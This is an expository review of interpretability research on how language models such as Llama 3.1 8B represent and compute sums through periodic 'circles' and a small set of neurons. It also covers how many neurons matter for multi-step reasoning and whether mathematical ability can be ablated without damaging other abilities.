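The periods 2, 5 and 10 reflect people's use of base 10. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained small models to add in other bases and found that the useful periods changed with the base. They were 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, which is 2 × 5, and 3, 5 and 15 in base 15, which is 3 × 5.

The same researchers give a good reason not to rely on a wave pattern alone, since it may be a trace of the training text that the model never uses to calculate. They found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and also in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a stronger wave of period 10 than a transformer (the type of network described so far) trained on the same text. Yet a linear probe could recover the last digit only from the transformer's number vectors. Feucht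 and colleagues went further than most earlier studies by testing the circles with interventions.

### Finding the sum inside the model

Feucht and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B plain sums of two numbers from 1 to 100, along with questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What is six months after August?" They first wanted to find the part of the residual stream that holds the result. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns this part by swapping it between prompts:

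- Run the model on two sums, such as 18 + 4 and 30 + 5, and save the residual stream at the last token after a chosen layer.
- Pick a small subspace. In the run on 18 + 4, replace only the part of the residual stream that lies in this subspace with the same part from 30 + 5.
- Check whether the model now answers 35 instead of 22.
- Adjust the directions, leaving the model's own weights alone, and repeat until as many swaps as possible give the intended answer.

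The researchers trained the subspace on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested it on 512 others. For plain addition, swapping 16 of the 4,096 directions just after layer 18 gave the intended answer 96.6% of the time.

They used the same method to find the inputs. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, they could swap the starting month while keeping the number of months to add, and the model gave the intended answer in 93.4% of tests. Just after it, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, and they could swap the result instead. This suggests that the feed-forward part of the layer combines the two inputs. For plain sums, swapping one of the two numbers worked only about 62% to 64% of the time even before the feed-forward part, so some of the combining may happen earlier.

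To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's value vector lies in the subspace for the sum. A score of 1 means the whole vector lies in the subspace, and 0 means none of it does. A random vector would score about 0.06 (the square root of 16/4,096). For addition, 28 neurons scored above 0.4, a threshold the researchers chose by eye, so the number has no special significance. But the same threshold selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

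This search needed no list of words and did not use accuracy to choose the neurons, so ablating them is a separate test. Other methods find many of the same neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) recovered 61% to 93% of them, depending on the task, by ranking neurons on their estimated influence on the answer.

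### Removing the 28, and removing everything else

The table shows the model's accuracy under three interventions on layer 18. The rows for hours, weekdays and months cover questions that add at most one full cycle, such as 12 months.

| Task | Intact model | 28 neurons set to zero | All other neurons in the layer set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 3.0% |
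| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 16.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 20.4% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 14.6% |

These tests do not include a comparison with 28 random neurons, but the third column of figures is nearly as informative. Removing the other 14,308 neurons all at once lowers the addition score by only eight points, so removing 28 of them would probably do very little, unless large effects happen to cancel out when all are removed together.

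Reversing the neurons' signs does more damage than removing the neurons. This may be because removal leaves later layers with less information about the sum, while reversal gives them wrong information. Reversal moves each pointer to the opposite side of its circle, for example from 2 to 7 on the circle with period 10.

The neurons also matter when the question is worded differently. Feucht and colleagues rephrased the weekday question as "Today is Friday. In three days, what day will it be?" The model answered 95.2% of these questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% without the 28 neurons and was 97.6% with only those neurons left in the layer.

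### Adding 18 and 4

To see what the 28 neurons do, the researchers trained probes to read the sum's position on circles of every period up to 150. The probes worked reliably for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the neurons fall into six groups with the same periods. For example, the activation of a neuron in the period 5 group rises and falls every five numbers, and its value vector shifts the sum's position on the circle with period 5. The value vectors of different groups are perpendicular, so each group can shift the position on its own circle without changing the positions on the others.

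One of the paper's examples is the question of what time it will be four hours after 18:00. The table shows which positions on the four circles have strongly active neurons.

| Period | 18 | 4 | Angles added | Numbers at the same position as 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | all even numbers |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 504° = 360° + 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, 27 … |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 432° = 360° + 72° | 2, 12, 32, 42 … |
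| 20 | 324° | 72° | 396° = 360° + 36° | 2, 42, 62 … |

Suppose only two neurons control the pointer for period 5, and their value vectors point to 0° and 90°. For a sum of 22, the pointer should be at 144°, which requires activations of −0.81 and 0.59, the cosine and sine of that angle. For a sum of 23, it should be at 216°, which requires −0.81 and −0.59. The value vectors stay the same, and changing the sign of the second activation moves the pointer from the mark for 2 to the mark for 3. Ablating the second neuron when the sum is 22 would leave the pointer at 180°, halfway between those marks.

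Llama uses six neurons for period 5, whose value vectors point in different directions. Each vector grows, shrinks or reverses with its neuron's activation, and their sum points roughly to the right mark. When the researchers kept the number of hours fixed and changed the starting time, the sum moved round the circle as expected.

The harder step is giving each neuron the right activation. Adding the angles 216° and 288° with the formula above means calculating (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95), which is −0.81, the cosine of 144°. This requires multiplying a value that depends on 18 by one that depends on 4. A gated neuron can do this by multiplying its two readings of the residual stream. For the hours questions, 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the number of hours to add. In one of these neurons, the first reading responds to starting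 times that are multiples of 5, and the second responds to numbers of hours that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5.

Feucht and colleagues plausibly suggest that these neurons use the multiplication to combine the two numbers. But the function f suppresses most negative values in one of the factors, so a single neuron cannot compute the formula exactly. In plain sums, both factors also depend on both numbers in all 28 neurons. So there is stronger evidence that the neurons move the pointers to the right place than that they use any particular formula.

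### Why the model needs several circles

Suppose that later layers score each candidate answer as Nanda's small network does, using the cosine of the gap on each circle, and give the four circles equal weight. The scores for 18 + 4 would be:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 21 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.07 |
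| 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 23 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| 24 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.31 |

The right answer, 22, scores well above its neighbours but ties with 2, because 20 is a multiple of all four periods. A circle with period 50 or 100 would break the tie, but the neurons for those periods are almost inactive on this prompt. Some other part of the model must therefore distinguish 22:00 from 02:00, perhaps by representing the answer's approximate size, as the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL do. Feucht and colleagues also suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods. When they kept only the 28 neurons in the layer, most of the new errors were in sums of two large numbers.

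Only two of the 28 neurons have period 2. Neuron 10297 is active when one number is even and the other is odd, so that the sum is odd, and neuron 1712 responds when both numbers are even, so that the sum is even. Their value vectors point in almost the same direction within the subspace for the sum, with a cosine similarity of 0.997. But neuron 1712's activation is always negative, so the two neurons push the pointer in opposite directions, which the value vectors alone don't show.

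When Feucht and colleagues set only these two neurons to zero at the last token, some probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. The table of scores shows how this can happen. Without the column for period 2, 22 scores 3 and 21 scores 2.07, a gap of 0.93 instead of 2.93. The right answer still scores higher than its neighbours, but a small error elsewhere can now reverse the order. The other groups still locate the answer roughly, but less precisely than with these two neurons.

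### Six months after August

To find the month six months after August, Llama seems to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 to February, rather than use a circle with 12 marks, one for each month. Llama does have such a circle at the position of the month's name in the prompt. But at the last token, where the model combines the month with the number to add, a circle for the resulting month does not reliably appear until layers 22 to 25.

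The researchers tested this by swapping results between plain sums and questions about months. When they patched the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Across months, weekdays and hours, such patches at layer 18 gave the intended answer at least 40% of the time, and for months they did about as well as the unpatched model. When the researchers instead patched the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. More than 60% of patches from months gave the expected number or that number plus 100, and none made the model name a month. Patched sums of 9 and 21 also gave different numbers, although both correspond to September.

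Answers such as 114 instead of 14 are consistent with the circles, because all six periods divide 100 and so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Questions about months, weekdays and hours involve only small sums, so they hardly require the model to represent the hundreds in another way.

The patches also help explain some of the model's mistakes. It answers every question about months correctly when the sum is 12 or less, but only 55% of those that run into another year. In many of the failures, the model adds correctly but fails to convert the total into a month. For "twenty months after October", for example, the total is 30, which must be converted to June. Patching the results of wrongly answered questions into a sum produced the correct total 63% of the time.

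Feucht and colleagues also tested whether the circles they had found with plain sums could be used to change answers about months. "Four months after March" gives 7, or July, so moving the pointers to 6 should change the answer to June. This worked well on average, but they had to make the pointers ten times as long as usual, and it mostly failed with some prompts, such as "three months after January". Later layers can therefore override the answer from layer 18.

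### Few neurons, but no single one

Addition in Llama 3.1 8B is thus concentrated in a few neurons but distributed among them. Most of what layer 18 contributes to a sum comes from 0.2% of its neurons, but none of them represents 22. Each group gives only a remainder, such as 2 after division by 5, and in most groups even the remainder depends on several activations together. Ablating one neuron at a time might only make the answer slightly less certain.

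There is good evidence that the 28 neurons are necessary for addition, but they are sufficient only within their own layer. Feucht and colleagues left every attention head and the neurons in the other 31 layers intact. The earlier layers still read the numbers and bring them together, and the later ones still turn the pointers into a word or numeral. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Llama can add with only 28 neurons.

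Tests that remove neurons from many layers at once give much larger counts than 28. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons, or 4,587, and set the rest to their average values. The model still solved 80% of the sums. Nikankin and colleagues' sets for Llama 3 8B had 3,200 neurons for each arithmetic operation. Many of the rules they describe for remainders or last digits could equally be described as parts of a circle, so the two descriptions are compatible.

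It is harder to tell whether these neurons are specific to addition. The 28 neurons serve four tasks with different vocabularies, which suggests that they handle addition in general rather than numerals or month names. But the experiments do not show whether removing the neurons affects unrelated abilities, such as grammar or factual recall. They also cover only one model, and other models may divide the task differently. In GPT-2 XL, Zhou and colleagues found that attention did most of the exact computation.

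Feucht and colleagues did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February. They also have no good explanation for how the model numbers weekdays. When they patched results from weekday questions into sums, the model behaved as if Monday were 5, but their interventions on the circles worked best when they counted Saturday as 0. Still, removing the 28 neurons clearly damages the model's answers about weekdays. They left out questions that count backwards, such as "four months before July", and every problem they tested needed only one addition.

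## How small a group of neurons can be shown to matter for multi-step reasoning?

A neuron's effect is harder to measure in a word problem solved by chain of thought than in a sum with one short answer, such as 18 + 4, because the solution can take hundreds of tokens and the neuron may matter for only a few of them. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) measured how much attention heads, single neurons and groups of neurons contribute to such solutions. The effects of neurons became reproducible only in groups of about 100.

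Mishra's practical concern was pruning, or deleting parts of a model so that it needs less compute to run. The experiments used four models that solve GSM8K problems step by step. Two are Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The other two are the same sizes, and DeepSeek trained them to imitate the written reasoning of its larger R1 model.

### Scoring the answer or the working

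Mishra scored each component by how much the model's loss rose without it. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The loss is 0 when p is 100% and 0.69 when p is 50%.

The score depends on which tokens the experimenter includes. By the time a model gives its final answer, it has usually stated the result already. In the chocolate problem, a model writes "74 − 35 = 39" before it writes "The answer is 39", so it only has to copy the 39. All four models gave the answer's tokens a typical probability of at least 99.6% when the working was in view, but only 19% to 29% when it was deleted. If the experimenter includes only the final answer, an attention head that helps the model choose subtraction could therefore score almost zero, because the model would still copy the answer correctly without it.

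To see whether this matters in practice, Mishra removed heads from each model, starting with those that scored lowest on the working, until accuracy had roughly halved. Mishra then removed the same number of heads from each intact model, this time choosing them by their scores on the answer.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before pruning | Extra points lost by scoring the answer | 95% interval |
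|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-trained, 1.5B | 40 of 336 | 63.0% | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 1.5B | 44 of 336 | 74.0% | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 |
| R1-trained, 7B | 118 of 784 | 71.2% | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 7B | 118 of 784 | 91.2% | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 |

Scoring the answer did far more damage to both smaller models in all five repeats, which used new samples of problems. It left them solving only about one problem in twenty. The results for the larger models are inconclusive because Mishra ran only three repeats and they varied widely.

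Copying cannot be the whole explanation. Mishra also scored the answer with the working deleted, which makes the answer hard to predict again. Pruning by that score was just as harmful, and the smaller models lost 27.6 and 35.9 points. A model may rely on different heads when it has to answer at once than when it writes out its steps, so studying the steps requires scoring them.

### From one neuron to a hundred

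Mishra next removed neurons from the smaller R1-trained model, which has 250,880 of them, and measured the loss on the working. The median effect of a single neuron was 0.000024, which changes a token's probability by about one part in 40,000. To estimate the measurement floor, Mishra disturbed the model by amounts as small as its rounding errors, and the loss shifted by 0.0001. The typical neuron's effect was about a quarter of that.

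The effects of single neurons were also not reproducible. Mishra split the solutions into two halves, ranked single neurons and groups of neurons by their effect on each half, and compared the rankings, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation. The agreement was 0.059 for single neurons, −0.366 for groups of three, 0.367 for groups of 30 and 0.781 for groups of 100. It stayed above 0.8 for larger groups.

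The effects of single neurons did not predict the effects of groups either. Removing a group of 100 neurons raised the loss in 45 of 50 groups, so most groups were helping the model. But when Mishra measured the neurons one at a time and added up their effects, the total was negative for all 50 groups, which would mean that removing any of the groups should lower the loss. The actual effect of removing a group was also typically only about a tenth the size of this total. Mishra concludes that the effects of individual neurons cancel, and that researchers should not try to measure the importance of reasoning components in groups smaller than about 100 neurons.

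Attention heads are much larger units than neurons, and the effect of removing a single head is sometimes easy to measure. In a preliminary test, removing one head cut the smaller R1-trained model's accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6%, and removing one from the larger model cut its accuracy from 68.8% to 1.4%. But in the larger model, one of three randomly chosen heads also lowered accuracy by 45 points when removed. Mishra draws no conclusion from this test, partly because the damaged models may have lost the ability to write sensible text.

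Other studies found an effect only after changing many heads at once. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes removing "receiver" heads, which attend strongly to a few earlier sentences, from a model that solved 64.1% of a set of competition problems. Removing 128 heads made no significant difference. Among the solutions the model finished, accuracy was 29% with 512 receiver heads removed and 39% with 512 random heads removed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) gave a very small Qwen model 32 simple word problems and copied the output of heads from runs with a chain of thought into runs without one. Copying one head at a time did not bring the model noticeably closer to its chain-of-thought behaviour, but copying a selected set together did.

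### What the measurement floor shows

Mishra's figures show that a typical neuron has very little effect on the average token of a solution, but some neurons could have larger effects. The figures also depend heavily on how Mishra formed the groups, which the paper does not explain.

The paper plots the groups' effects in thousandths of a unit of loss, so the groups were probably random, or at least not selected for importance. Random groups could easily miss a small set of crucial neurons. If 28 of the model's 250,880 neurons were essential, fifty random groups of 100 would cover only 2% of the model's neurons and have a 57% chance of missing all 28. Even if one group contained an essential neuron, the medians would hardly change. The effect of an arbitrary group therefore becomes measurable at 100 neurons, but a well-chosen group could be much smaller and still have a measurable effect.

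The floor also depends on the instrument. Mishra ran the models in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, and a more precise format should lower the floor. More data should help too. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 on single inputs, with no approximation, and found that it varied a great deal between inputs of the same kind. A standard formula estimates how agreement r between two halves would grow with k times as much data:

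new agreement = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Raising r from 0.059 to 0.7 would take about 37 times as much data. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the errors are independent and that the 0.059 reflects a real signal. The −0.366 for groups of three shows how imprecise these figures are, since pure noise should give a value near 0.

Better ways of estimating importance can also reveal smaller sets. Arora and colleagues found their small circuit for subject-verb agreement only after replacing a standard method that made it look larger. Mishra's fast estimate for single neurons failed the paper's own check, with a rank agreement of only 0.65 with real ablations. This makes it a poor guide for choosing individual neurons, but 0.65 would be hard to reach if all single-neuron effects were noise, so some neurons probably have measurable effects.

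The 90% figure makes the claim about cancellation look stronger than it is. If opposite effects simply cancel, as in the earlier example of two neurons that add 5 and subtract 4.9, the effect of removing both equals the sum of the effects of removing each alone. In Mishra's data, the combined effect differs from that sum. Either the neurons interact, so that the effect of removing one depends on which others remain, or the single-neuron measurements share an error.

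Even a small shared error could make all 50 totals negative. If every single-neuron effect were measured too low by 0.00002, a fifth of the measurement floor, the sum for 100 neurons would be too low by 0.002, which could outweigh the group's real effect. Independent errors would make some totals too high and others too low.

Interactions do occur, but they are clearest among components that do the same job. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a test on 11 GPT-2 attention heads that help the model work out which of two people receives something. Removing all 11 together lowered the model's preference for the right name by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 obtained by adding up the effects of removing each one alone. For a random set of the same size, the combined effect was about equal to the sum of the single effects. A large interaction in every one of Mishra's groups would therefore be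 surprising if those groups were random.

### Why a few neurons can matter for one sum

Mishra's result seems to conflict with the finding that 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B perform much of the computation for adding two numbers. The models and the measurements both differ, and the difference in measurements alone could explain the conflict.

Mishra averaged the loss over the whole solution, including many words that an addition neuron does not affect. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens, three of which are the results of sums. If removing the 28 neurons cut the probability of a correct result from 95% to 24%, the loss on each result would rise by about 1.4. The average over the solution would rise by 3 × 1.4 / 200 = 0.021, about 200 times Mishra's floor. If removing just one of the neurons raised the loss on each result by 0.005, the average would rise by 0.000075, which is below the floor. Mishra's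 method would then detect the neurons as a group but not individually.

Redundancy can widen the gap between the effect of removing one neuron and the effect of removing a group. Shilov and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that the model repeatedly uses together, and found six that make it continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. They first removed almost all the other neurons in the six layers concerned, then measured how far the model's predictions differed from the intact model's. With all six neurons in place, the distance was 0.06. Removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07, removing a particular three raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56.

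Some groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier text, removing a single neuron raised the distance from 0.05 to 7.37. The model also needs to copy during arithmetic reasoning, when it carries an earlier result such as 74 into the next line, but the researchers did not test word problems.

Researchers have found small groups of neurons that matter for single calculations in ordinary text. One group has eight neurons in layers 18 and 19. When a sentence gives a total of 43 cases, 40 of them at a border, the intact model gives "three" an 88% probability of coming next. Without those eight neurons, "four" becomes more likely than "three". Another group, of 42 neurons in four layers, helps the model complete "799 = 17 ×" with 47. Without that group, the model's top answer is 43.

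A model could therefore rely on a small group of neurons at each step of a solution and still use thousands overall, because each step may need a different group. This would fit both sets of results, but nobody has yet traced a complete word problem in this way. Shilov and colleagues tested neurons only at the last token of each prompt, so their method would miss neurons that work together across several tokens. Their groups of up to 128 neurons also accounted for at least one layer's contribution in only 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They note that their method may have missed small groups for some of the other prompts.

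### Neurons for reasoning, or neurons for everything

The neurons with the largest effects on a solution might be important for all text. To look for neurons specific to reasoning, Mishra subtracted each component's importance for matched text without reasoning from its importance for reasoning. The table shows how much the loss on the working rose when Mishra removed the neurons ranked highest by this difference, and when Mishra removed those ranked highest by importance for reasoning with nothing subtracted.

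| Share of neurons removed | Highest "reasoning-specific" importance | Highest importance with nothing subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| 10% | 1.47 | 1.68 |

Removing the top 1% of neurons, or about 2,500, raised the loss by 0.70, which halves the typical probability of each token. Removing random groups raised the loss by only 0.007 to 0.085, so removing the top 1% did at least eight times as much damage as removing any random group. Removing ten times as many neurons multiplied the damage by only 2.4. Mishra's own data show that importance is quite concentrated, even though it is hard to measure for single neurons.

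Mishra infers from the table that reasoning-specific neurons are mostly the same ones that matter in general, and that pruning should spare the neurons that matter most overall. The results support the pruning advice but not the claim about the neurons. A neuron that the model needs for every sentence would rank high in the right-hand column and low in the middle one, and removing it would ruin reasoning along with everything else. Removing the right-hand set should therefore damage reasoning more than removing the middle set, even if separate reasoning neurons exist. A better test would measure whether removing the reasoning-specific set leaves other abilities intact.

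Mishra also compared rankings of attention heads by reasoning-specific and general importance. The two rankings differed about as much as reasoning-specific rankings from two halves of the data differed from each other, so the reasoning-specific ranking was too noisy to show whether the two kinds of importance differ.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) reports a test on Llama 3 8B Instruct that masked several hundred neurons, or 0.1% to 0.2% of the total, selected for their importance to GSM8K word problems. This hurt performance on GSM8K much more than masking random neurons did, and had little effect on ARC, a set of school science questions. But masking neurons selected for ARC hurt performance on both tasks. Word problems may therefore need many of the neurons that science questions need, along with some of their own.

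If the same neurons mattered for every task, separate searches should also find similar sets. *RACE* (2026) compared the top 1% of feed-forward neurons for three kinds of task, including Python programming, and found that only 8.5% of the neurons in the combined sets appeared in all three. Li and Subramani found that the neuron sets for most pairs of their tasks overlapped by at most 19%. These low overlaps are weak evidence that each task has its own neurons, because Li and Subramani's two search methods produced sets that overlapped about as little for a single task. Much of the difference between tasks could therefore be noise.

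### The smallest sets that change the results

The smallest group would be tiny if any loss of reasoning counted. Qin and colleagues found that each of Mishra's four models collapsed when they set between 3 and 23 units to zero. In three models with about 70 billion parameters, scores on mathematics, programming and factual questions all fell to zero, so these units are not specific to reasoning. Most of them are also entries in the output of feed-forward layers, not neurons. When the team instead removed 10 of the most important neurons from Llama 3.2 3B, its perplexity rose only from 13.5 to 16.5.

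These collapses also show that removing single units can be misleading. Llama 3.2 1B has four critical units. Its perplexity was 17.9 with all four intact and stayed below 25 when Qin and colleagues removed any three, but it rose to about 1.6 million when they removed all four.

Dong and colleagues identified the smallest set of neurons tied to success on multi-step problems. They tried to improve reasoning rather than damage it. In Qwen3 1.7B, they used the neurons whose average activation had opposite signs in correct and incorrect solutions. While the model wrote a new solution, they moved these neurons' activations towards their values in correct solutions, but only if a separate classifier predicted that the model would otherwise fail.

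The method worked best with about 50 neurons, or 0.03% of the total. On problems from AIME, an American high-school math competition, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 60.9% for the 2024 set and from 40.9% to 54.5% for the 2025 set. Steering random neurons lowered accuracy to 34.8% for 2024 and 27.3% for 2025. With 2,000 selected neurons, accuracy on the 2024 set was about 6 points lower than with 50.

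These percentages imply that the two AIME test sets had only 23 and 22 problems, so the method added just three correct answers to each, and 50 neurons outperformed 2,000 by only one or two problems. On the much larger GSM8K, accuracy rose from 88.3% to 89.1%. Some of the AIME gain came from the classifier, since without it the method added only two correct answers to the first set and one to the second.

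The neurons also seem useful beyond the problems used to find them. Steering neurons selected on AIME raised GSM8K accuracy to 89.4%, slightly more than steering those selected on GSM8K itself, and also improved scores on programming tasks. The neurons may therefore affect something that many kinds of problem share, such as how carefully the model checks its work, rather than arithmetic in particular. Steering these neurons can influence a solution, but Dong and colleagues did not remove them, so it is unclear whether the model needs them to reason.

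## Can mathematics be removed without damaging other abilities?

Researchers can destroy most of a small model's ability to solve maths problems while doing much less damage to its reading and general knowledge. They have not shown they can do this without also damaging its ability to program, which seems to rely on some of the same neurons. The sets they remove are also large, with hundreds to thousands of neurons or millions of weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

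### Double dissociation

The best evidence that two abilities are separate is a double dissociation, in which removing one set of neurons harms the first ability but spares the second, and removing another set does the reverse. Researchers first looked for this pattern in people with brain injuries. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, give the example of damage to the language regions of the left hemisphere, which can severely impair language but leave formal reasoning intact. A double dissociation would also require patients with impaired formal reasoning but intact language.

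If removing one set of neurons harms word problems but spares reading, that result alone is weaker evidence than the full pattern, because word problems may simply be easier to disrupt. Suppose a word problem takes 100 correct tokens in a row and a reading question takes one. If general damage lowers the chance of getting each token right from 99% to 97%, accuracy on the word problem falls from 37% to 5%, while accuracy on the reading question falls only from 99% to 97%. The experimenter could mistake this general damage for the removal of arithmetic reasoning. General damage can't also explain why removing a different set harms reading but spares word problems, because it should harm word problems first.

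The earlier masking test on Llama 3 8B Instruct produced only half of the pattern, because masking the neurons for science questions also harmed the model's performance on word problems.

Even a full double dissociation can be misleading if the two tasks require answers in different formats. Removing the neurons that produce digits would harm performance on word problems, and removing the neurons that produce option letters would harm performance on multiple-choice reading questions, even if neither set was involved in reasoning.

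### Weights that matter only for mathematics

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, removed single weights instead of whole neurons. Every entry in a neuron's reading vectors and value vector is a weight, so one neuron has thousands of them. The researchers scored each weight with a simple formula:

score = |weight| × size of the input that it multiplies

A weight of 0.02 with an input of size 50 scores 1, while a weight of 0.5 with an input of size 1 scores 0.5. A small weight can therefore matter more than a large one if its input is large enough.

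The search had three steps:

- Score every weight on 500 GSM8K problems, and again on 500 questions from a different task. This was either a reading-comprehension test or MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects.
- In each layer, list the highest-scoring weights for each task, for example the top 15%.
- Cross out every weight on the maths list that is also on the other list, and set the remaining ones to zero.

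In Llama 3.2 1B, this left 1.51% of the model's weights to remove when the other task was MMLU and 1.84% when it was reading comprehension, roughly 20 million weights in each case. More than four-fifths of the weights on the maths list were also on the other task's list. Skipping the third step and removing the whole maths list made the model lose its other abilities too.

Removing only the remaining weights wiped out nearly all of the model's ability to solve GSM8K problems. Its scores on reading comprehension and MMLU fell about as much as when the researchers removed the same number of randomly chosen weights. They found the same pattern in four other models with up to eight billion parameters. The loss extended to three maths tests not used in the search, but the models mostly kept their scores on tests of common sense and on predicting ordinary text.

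The set was also reproducible. Searches on two different samples of at least 100 questions per task found sets that overlapped by about 95%, far more than is usual in searches for important neurons. Some of this overlap comes from the formula, because the values of the weights don't change between samples.

Multiplying the selected weights by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the largest model, raised GSM8K accuracy by three to six percentage points. Doing the same to random weights helped only sometimes.

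This is a single dissociation, since Christ and colleagues did not remove the weights that matter for reading but not for mathematics. Some of their results suggest that GSM8K is easy to disrupt. When they used only one question from each task to search for weights, the selection depended much more on chance. Removing those weights still destroyed performance on GSM8K and did more damage to the other tasks.

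The comparison with random weights is also uneven, because every weight in the maths set ranked near the top of its layer for importance, while most random weights do very little. Removing the weights that matter only for reading would have been a fairer comparison, and would also have tested for the other half of the double dissociation. On the other hand, one of the three additional maths tests was multiple-choice, so the damage was not limited to tasks requiring long written solutions.

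In one of the paper's examples, Betty is saving for a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15, her grandparents give her twice as much, and the problem is to find how much more she needs. The intact model correctly answers $5. The damaged model writes over and over that one relative or another gave Betty $15 as a gift, and never attempts a sum. It can still write a coherent paragraph about a medical question, so it has not lost the ability to write at length. But Christ and colleagues did not test it on bare sums such as 50 + 15, so it is unclear whether it lost the ability to calculate, to choose the right steps or to write them out.

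### Neurons for formal reasoning

Han and colleagues tested whether either of two abilities can be damaged without damaging the other. They used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks. They divided the tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning because the human brain has separate networks for these. Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

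The researchers estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying the difference between its activations on the two versions by the effect of a small change in its activation on the answer. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on 86 + 15 and 1.2 on 86 + 16, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the lead of "101" over "102". Its score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). On average, two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of their combined selected neurons, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains.

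They then replaced the activations of one task's neurons while the model worked on another task, using the activations those neurons would have had on the other version of the problem. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Domain | Its neurons altered: fall on other tasks in the domain | Its neurons altered: fall in other domains | Other domains' neurons altered: fall in this domain |
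|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Formal reasoning and language show a clear double dissociation. The effect for social reasoning was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, which might produce this pattern by itself. To check, the researchers grouped the tasks by prompt similarity as well as by shared neurons. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the four domains, the grouping by neurons scored 0.78, and the grouping by the best measure of prompt similarity scored 0.39. Wording may therefore explain part of the pattern, but probably not all of it.

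The amount of damage depends on how the researchers altered the neurons. In Qwen2.5 32B, inserting activations from the other version of the problem lowered accuracy on formal reasoning by 32.9 points. Setting the same neurons to zero lowered it by only 6.2 points, and lowered accuracy in other domains by 0.7 points. The inserted activations push the model towards a particular wrong answer, which zeroing does not do. So these neurons are fairly specific to formal reasoning, but the model can do most of its formal reasoning without them.

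The results provide less evidence about mathematics than the label "formal reasoning" might suggest. The domain combines nine arithmetic tasks with four in logic and seven in programming and simple algorithms, and Han and colleagues do not report separate damage figures for arithmetic. The arithmetic tasks are sums and simple equations, in digits or words, that the model must answer immediately. They test calculation and do not include word problems with written steps.

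The researchers also give an example from ordinary writing, in which they asked Qwen2.5 32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. The model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right when they set its language neurons to zero, and it wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong when they set its physical-reasoning neurons to zero instead. This is only one physics question in one model, and the researchers removed 5% of the neurons each time, or about 88,000, so that the effects would show in a single answer.

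### Code neurons and word problems

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, selected neurons by their activity instead of by their effect on the answer. They measured each neuron's average activity on English, Spanish and Chinese text and on Python code, then calculated each category's share of the total. For example, a neuron that averages 0.6 on code, 0.2 on English and 0.1 on each of the other two has a code share of 60%. For each category, they set the 2% of neurons with the highest share to zero, which was about 4,600 to 9,200 neurons in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and compared the damage with that from zeroing the same number of random neurons.

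Removing the neurons for one language, or for code, raised the model's loss on that kind of text by an average of 1.8 to 3.4 more than removing random neurons did, depending on the model. This divides the typical probability of the correct token by 6 to 29. Loss on the other kinds of text barely changed.

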